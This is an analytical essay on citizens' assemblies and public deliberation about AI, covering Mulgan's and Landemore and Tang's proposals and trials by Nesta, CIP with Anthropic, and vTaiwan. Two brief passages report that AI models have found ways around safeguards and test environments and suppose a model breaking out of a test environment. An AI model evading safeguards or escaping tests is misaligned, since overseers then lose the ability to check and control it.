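Mulgan's 2019 argument suggests that an assembly would do better to work through particular incidents, real or imagined, and say what officials should be free to do in each. If it states a society's values in general terms, it may only produce another list of principles that conflict when applied.

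### Could AI work out what the public wants?

In a post on "AI for good", which cites the June 2018 poll as recent, Nesta considered whether software might find out what matters to the public more cheaply than an assembly. It dismissed proposals to let AI deduce the public mood and save the trouble of elections, and said one of them, by César Hidalgo, "verges on parody". It spoke better of Polis. Mulgan probably wrote the post, because it contains the same complaints about Facebook's ethics advisers and about trolley problems (puzzles over whom a driverless car should save) that he made under his own name in 2019.

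He gives no reason in the post for dismissing the idea, but his other work contains one. If people form their judgement by working through a case together, they often have no settled view beforehand for software to find. He also told the Carnegie Council that he wants leaders who can explain how they reached a judgement and answer for it, but nobody can hold a prediction of public opinion to account in that way.

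Landemore is willing to give AI a larger role. In her August essay she proposes that the big AI companies use their models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and to produce a draft global constitution for AI within months. She acknowledges the dangers, citing an Economist investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and narrowed the world's moral diversity. So she adds two slower stages, an online deliberation among people and then assemblies around the world, ending in a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. These stages address much of the problem, though whoever writes the first draft will still influence what everyone discusses later.

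### Who chooses the question?

Mulgan is aware of that influence, and told the Carnegie Council that the power to frame an argument is in some ways "the most powerful power". He chooses to discuss AI that people already use. In the 2019 essay he gave trolley problems and the singularity (a hypothetical point at which machines outrun human intelligence and control) as examples of interesting but irrelevant questions. He wrote that hardly anyone has ever had to make a trolley-problem choice, while algorithms were already making crucial decisions about medical treatment, probation and mortgages with little scrutiny.

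He kept to this view as worries about AI grew. In 2023 he complained of "wild claims of existential risk". In the Carnegie Council interview he criticised Rishi Sunak for treating safety as the only issue that matters, and said AI scientists had done an "amazing but very unhealthy job" of blocking debate about the details of how society should adapt.

There is a good case for his preference. Citizens have limited time, and a panel can learn enough about probation software in a weekend to say something useful about it. Its members have no experience of human extinction to draw on, so they would have to defer to experts. Some of the research is also weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that the debate was fragmented and that the papers made many bold claims they often failed to substantiate.

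However, weak arguments for a danger do not show that the danger is small. Mulgan himself takes some catastrophic risks seriously, and begins his book with the laboratories in big cities that handle the most dangerous pathogens. His examples from 2019 are also out of date. Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026) report in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that AI models have begun to find ways around safeguards and test environments, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown. Mulgan objected to trolley problems because almost nobody faces the choice, but company executives now do have to choose how fast to develop AI, so his objection does not apply to that question.

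Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Austin also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the benefits of the technology. That statement is a judgement about what matters, and on Mulgan's reasoning Altman's technical knowledge gives him no special authority to make it.

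Organisers frame the debate as firmly by keeping extinction off the agenda as by allowing nothing else. In *Can democratic deliberation help the practice of democracy?*, Pielke recalls that he, Eva Lövbrand and Silke Beck argued that expert-led deliberation may turn out to be technocracy in democratic language. That could happen under either kind of organiser.

Some people who worry about AI safety have the opposite fear. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a warning that safety would not come up by default in assemblies outside a few countries, and that a global assembly held too soon might lock in its conclusions. It compares this to an imaginary climate assembly in the early 1970s that prioritised air pollution and left climate change for later. Mulgan's ideas offer some protection against both dangers. His six-stage model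 of a decision lets many people help frame the question, so participants could help choose the topics. An assembly that wrote its conclusions as ethical strings would also state what should make people reconsider them.

### Should an assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

Landemore and Tang want to put the largest of these questions to the public, which is how fast companies should develop frontier AI, the most capable models. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already made the case for random selection. Landemore and Tang's 2026 essay starts from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both called for a slower pace. The companies can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears its rivals, and the US and Chinese governments fear each other.

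The authors compare this to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory where hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Invented numbers show how it works. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to one company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 3 |

Slowing down is the company's best choice if its rival does the same. If the company puts the chance of that at *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3, so the company should slow down when *p* is above three quarters. The problem is therefore whether the company trusts its rival enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing against a rival that had slowed down would be worth more than 4, so the company would race even if it trusted the rival completely.

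Trust requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. But the companies hire these evaluators and define the risk levels they judge against, which will do little to reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Most people drawn by lottery from the whole world would have no stake in the AI race, unlike nearly everyone who understands frontier AI well, and all of them would bear the consequences of a disaster.

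Much depends on whether the stag hunt is the right model. The argument rests on the assumption that winning the race brings only a temporary lead, which might ruin everyone. A government that expected a lasting advantage would be in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, and learning that its rival had slowed down would give it no reason to do the same.

Mulgan agrees with them on much. He doesn't think scientists or companies should decide how much risk is acceptable, and he told the Carnegie Council that the world may eventually need a body able to penalise countries or companies that do "something crazy". But he wants shared knowledge of what is happening first. He also regards politics and governments as society's only collective means of steering technology because they pass laws and control funds, powers that an assembly independent of governments would lack.

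Landemore accepted in August that a global constitution for AI would be binding only in the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is, as a norm that gains weight over decades. That is too slow to reassure a company deciding this year whether to race. She suggests penalties for those who refuse to take part, such as exclusion from chip supply arrangements, but governments and companies would have to impose them.

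Mulgan's method would probably make the assembly more useful, though he has not proposed this. He would want to break the general question "How fast?" into specific cases. An assembly might agree that a company may train a more capable model if outside evaluators can inspect it throughout, and that the company must stop if the model breaks out of a test environment. The assembly would set the conditions, evaluators would check that companies met them, and governments would enforce them, although Washington and Beijing would still have to enforce limits that neither had written. Companies would no longer define the risks for themselves, which is the fault Landemore and Tang find in the present arrangements, and people chosen by lottery would not have to inspect models.

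## What have trials of public deliberation on AI shown?

Several organisations have asked members of the public to learn about AI, discuss it and say what they would accept. Mulgan favours this kind of process but ran none of these trials. Nesta's took place six years after he left, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), whose founders helped him design the Global AI Observatory, runs its own. How much the trials prove depends on who chose the question, who paid, whether participants changed their minds and whether anyone had to act on the result.

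### Nesta's assessment of Magic Notes

Magic Notes is an AI tool for social workers, made by the British company Beam. It records a meeting, transcribes it and drafts a summary, which the social worker corrects before it goes into the case file. In September and October 2025, Nesta asked 137 people what they thought of it and published the results in *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* A group of 101 broadly reflected the UK population, and the other 36 were receiving social care. They met in 18 workshops of about three and a half hours each, half of them online.

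Participants watched short videos about AI, social care and the tool, talked in small groups and answered polls as they went. Each workshop had nine discussions of between 5 and 12 minutes, so participants had at most 108 minutes to talk, less than the length of the workshops suggests.

Among the 101 members of the general public, 74 per cent agreed that the tool's benefits outweighed its risks, 11 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Only 13 per cent were satisfied with the present social care process, so Magic Notes did not have to be very good to seem an improvement. In the same group, 83 per cent felt positive about social workers using it, compared with 75 per cent of the 36 people receiving care. Nesta found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but with so few people receiving care in the sample, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

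Participants worried most about inaccuracy, especially when someone has a strong accent. They also feared that social workers would stop correcting the summaries. If staff are so overworked that they need the tool, one person asked, "are they actually going to check the notes?" Nesta turned these concerns into advice for councils:

- have managers spot-check the summaries;
- retrain staff when Beam adds features;
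- write clear rules for people who refuse consent and for sensitive cases, such as abuse;
- encourage staff to report mistakes;
- monitor the effects on waiting lists, on people receiving care and on social workers;
- consult the public before deciding to use a tool.

It recommended that Beam involve people who receive care in its research, offer top-up training, build features that encourage careful checking and help councils share lessons. Participants also liked the idea of software that spots patterns across cases, but Nesta said this would need a new assessment, as would removing the human check or letting the tool recommend who is eligible for care.

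The result looks a lot like one of Mulgan's ethical strings, though the triggers for reconsidering it are loose. For example, a change that makes the tool less accurate should lead to a new assessment, but Nesta does not say how large the drop in accuracy must be, and nobody has to suspend the tool in the meantime.

### Did the workshops change minds?

Nesta measured some attitudes before and after the discussion. The share of participants who trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly rose from 46 to 58 per cent, and more people said they knew how public services could use AI. But Nesta asked whether the benefits of Magic Notes outweighed its risks only afterwards, so the 74 per cent figure isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind about the tool. Participants worried less about Magic Notes than they had about AI in general, but a note-taking tool is less alarming to begin with.

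Nesta describes no comparison group either. Trust may have risen because of the discussion, because of the videos, or because participants were paid and spent an afternoon with friendly facilitators that they rated 9 out of 10 for enjoyment. A second group that watched the videos without discussing them would have helped separate these explanations.

The participants were also more trusting than the public from the start. Nesta has published two conflicting figures for trust among UK adults, both from a survey it commissioned that November. Its press release gives 40 per cent, while its *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust* gives 23 per cent. Both are below the participants' initial 46 per cent.

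Beam was also involved in producing the evidence. An independent expert assessed Magic Notes, but relied mainly on surveys and interviews from council pilots and on tests by Beam's own engineers. Beam reviewed the video scripts for accuracy and balance, and one of its staff sat on the project's advisory group. Beam did not pay for the work; Nesta had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

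Nesta's first pilot, in May and June 2025, provides the best evidence that the process does not simply produce approval. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports how 144 people judged Consult, a government tool that sorts the public's replies to consultations into themes. Only 45 per cent thought its benefits outweighed its risks. More than three quarters were concerned that someone might manipulate the model, even after hearing what the developers planned to do about it. Yet trust in public bodies' use of AI rose by 11 points, almost as much as in the Magic Notes workshops. It seems that people can grow to trust an institution more while still doubting its product, which fits Mulgan's argument that engagement should produce informed trust.

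Less reassuringly, Nesta concluded that the ratings for both tools "suggest overall public satisfaction", although the figure was 45 per cent for one and 74 per cent for the other. It is hard to know what rating Nesta would have counted as a failure. Kathy Peach, who directs the Nesta centre that ran the trials, said the process helps people "to overcome initial concerns they may have about a tool". That is a strange aim for an assessment, because some initial concerns are correct.

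The results were not binding. Nesta reports that both developers accepted all the recommendations, and the government team said it was already testing alternatives to OpenAI's model, which had worried participants. Beam also said it was already working on many of the suggestions, so it is difficult to tell what the public changed. Councils decided whether to use Magic Notes, and more than 100 were piloting it before the workshops began. Several groups told Nesta it should have asked them sooner. The tool has since spread to 65,000 practitioners in over 200 organisations, according to Social Enterprise UK.

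### Who wants to be consulted?

Most people seem to want the public consulted before AI is fully rolled out. For Nesta's November survey, Opinium polled 2,050 UK adults. Asked to choose between contrasting views, 52 per cent leaned towards the view that the public must be consulted before AI is introduced in the public sector, while only 20 per cent thought experts were better equipped to decide. Asked when consultation should happen, 27 per cent said during testing and 28 per cent said after the trial but before the full rollout.

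This is good evidence that people dislike being left out, but weaker evidence for deliberation. "Consulted" could mean filling in a web form, and people may want the public to have a say without wanting to give up an afternoon themselves. The survey also can't replace the missing "before" measure for Magic Notes. Only 29 per cent supported using AI in social care, far below the 83 per cent who felt positive in the workshops, but someone could reasonably oppose AI in social care as a whole and still accept a note-taking tool.

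### A constitution from the public

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) has worked closer to the companies that build the models. In 2023 it ran a series of "alignment assemblies", which it lists in *A Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024). In one, delegates to the US State Department's Summit for Democracy looked for points of agreement on governing AI. Another, with Taiwan's digital ministry, identified what the public wanted from policy on generative AI, and one with OpenAI ranked the risks that most concerned Americans. CIP also supported an exercise that gave Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, six principles on the use of licensed work to train AI.

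The most ambitious trial was with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a "constitution", which at the time was a list of principles written by its staff. During training, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and many such choices shape how the final model behaves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when the public supplied the principles instead.

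Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. In total, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training could not achieve, which left 275 statements.

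The researchers then ranked the statements by Polis's cross-group score and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. Most statements caused little conflict, with the typical one dividing people about as much as a vote of 80 per cent in favour and 5 per cent against. The public's constitution shared roughly half its ideas with Anthropic's, but put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities.

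Finally, they trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The models also differed in manner. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer.

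So public input can change a model without making it less capable. But the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post on the same experiment, calls the difference in bias small. Participants only voted in Polis, and nobody measured whether their views changed. The researchers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in pilots. This made the exercise easier to run but excluded people whom a citizens' assembly would have taught about AI.

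The method also set aside the hardest disagreements. It left out one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, because neither won support across both opinion groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between the remaining principles. Mulgan saw the same weakness in codes of ethics.

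The effect on Anthropic's products was modest. CIP wrote in its roadmap that the version of Claude released in March 2024 "was based on the constitution we created". Anthropic said only that it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning. It had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but did not mention a public process in its announcement. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that such a thorough document can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

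### CIP's work in 2025 and 2026

CIP has since moved from writing rules to regular international consultation. Its Global Dialogues ask people around the world about AI every other month, using an online system in which AI facilitates and translates. CIP's *Democracy and AI* (2025) reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants that year, while its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000. The smaller number of participants is more plausible, since a typical round has about 1,000. A May 2026 CIP post drew on answers from 1,041 people in 64 countries.

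It is doubtful how far this counts as deliberation. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says the dialogues draw out considered judgements after people have faced trade-offs and disagreement, but it told a reader that it had "surveyed" 1,000 participants in one round. It planned to start following the same people over time only in 2026, so the earlier rounds provide little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Some answers are awkward for supporters of democratic control. For example, 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

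CIP's other main project, Weval, turns public and expert priorities into tests of AI models. In one process, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives worked out what counts as political bias in a chatbot. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers, with over 70 per cent agreement across the political groups. Writing tests seems a better use of public input than listing principles, because each prompt is a specific case of the kind Mulgan prefers.

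A developer can also run such a test on every new model without reconvening the participants. CIP says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes have used findings from the dialogues, and that Weval influenced the tuning and release of models. CIP does not name a decision that changed as a result.

### Two trials with nowhere to land

The problem of uptake was clearest in a 2023 project by vTaiwan, the think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. OpenAI funded it as one of ten experiments in democratic input. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1,000 people took part in Polis conversations, first to set priorities for governing AI and then to examine a contentious question more closely. Most were volunteers recruited through networks and social media. In the international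 group, half worked in or around AI and about 65 per cent were men.

Participants set priorities easily, with at least 70 per cent of voters agreeing on 307 of the 389 statements. It was harder to decide whether an AI system should change its answers on subjects such as women's rights to suit local law and culture. Participants voted 195 to 74 against the idea that ChatGPT should follow the laws of a country that does not respect human rights, but agreed, by 144 to 106, that it should reflect religious traditions in very religious countries.

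This is some evidence against Mulgan's guess that cultural differences shrink when people consider specific examples, but it isn't decisive. The organisers had picked the topic because it was divisive, and participants voted on general rules without working through a real conversation, such as one between a teenager and a chatbot.

The project borrowed vTaiwan's methods but lacked its link to parliament. The organisers gave the results to OpenAI. Devine and colleagues concluded that future exercises must connect deliberation to power, since AI governance is political as well as technical.

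Connected by Data's People's Panel on AI had a similar difficulty. In November 2023 it brought 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a programme of events alongside the Bletchley summit, where they listened to the speakers and then gave recommendations. They reached people who work on AI policy, but they had no place at the summit itself, and no government had to reply to them.

### Can a company commission its own oversight?

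Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext (also called DemNext), put the underlying worry to a conference in Brussels. According to DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she asked whether a process commissioned by the organisation it is meant to govern can ever be genuine democratic oversight, or is only a sophisticated way of seeking legitimacy. She made three criticisms of the AI companies' experiments: the companies set the agenda, the public's input does not bind them, and the methods fall short of democratic standards. The main trials compare as follows:

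| Trial | Who set the question | Who paid | Evidence of changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Notes | Nesta, with the developer reviewing the scripts | Future of Life Institute | Trust in public bodies rose; no earlier measure of views on the tool |
| Public constitution | Anthropic and CIP; participants proposed the rules | Anthropic trained the models; CIP runs on grants | Not measured |
| Global Dialogues | CIP | Foundations and other donors, including Google.org | Little; CIP planned to follow the same people from 2026 |
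| vTaiwan and partners | Participants set priorities; organisers chose the closer question | OpenAI | Not measured |

The organisers accept part of the criticism. Anthropic said it ran the experiment because it had played an outsized role in choosing Claude's values by writing the model's constitution itself. It let CIP moderate the statements alone, and it published the data and a long list of its judgement calls so that outsiders can check how it turned the public's statements into rules. CIP wrote in its roadmap that there is more to democracy than public input. It hopes that by 2030 institutions will be able to "compel action based on the public interest", which implies that they can't yet.

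This is a good defence of the trials as research, but it doesn't make them oversight. An overseer has to be able to examine things a company would rather not discuss and make it change course. Anthropic asked the public how a chatbot should talk, but not whether to build a more powerful one.

Governments also commission citizens' assemblies on their own policies, so commissioning alone is not the problem. But voters can punish a government that ignores an assembly, while a company answers mainly to its investors and customers. A company could narrow this gap in accountability by promising in advance to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly why not, and by letting someone else choose the questions and the evidence. Chwalisz herself calls the experiments important building blocks.

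### From one tool to frontier AI

People can judge Magic Notes in an afternoon because it does one job in a familiar service, and a council that dislikes the results can stop using it. A frontier model does thousands of jobs and affects people in countries that have no authority over its developer. Even the Magic Notes participants could set conditions only for the tool, and had no say over how OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model it mostly ran on at the time. Nesta says it used to involve people earlier, in choosing problems and gathering data, but that this has become harder now that a handful of companies make the models most other tools depend on.

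Deliberation about the models themselves would have to be international, and every way of organising it involves a trade-off. An online round like CIP's can reach 1,000 people in dozens of countries within weeks, but gives them little chance to learn or argue. An open invitation is also cheap. OpenAI gave each of its ten teams $100,000, and the vTaiwan project reached people in 52 countries, but 52 per cent of its international group came from Britain.

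A global assembly chosen by lottery, like the one Landemore and Tang propose, would be more representative and give people time to think, but it would cost far more. Nesta's online participants received £70 for three and a half hours, or £20 an hour. At that rate, paying 100 people for 40 hours would cost £80,000. If they met in groups of seven or eight, as in Nesta's workshops, they would also need about 520 hours of facilitation, with interpreters in most groups. Organisers would have to find people by lottery even in countries with no reliable list of residents.

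Connected by Data sketched the option of regional panels that review an existing scientific report. These would probably cost less, because scientists would already have gathered the evidence, and they would report to a body that was expecting to hear from them. But the scientists would largely decide what the public discussed.

The time an assembly takes may be a more serious problem than its cost. An assembly that took a year to recruit, brief and hear its members would be discussing models that companies had already replaced. It would do better to decide on conditions that would also apply to later models.
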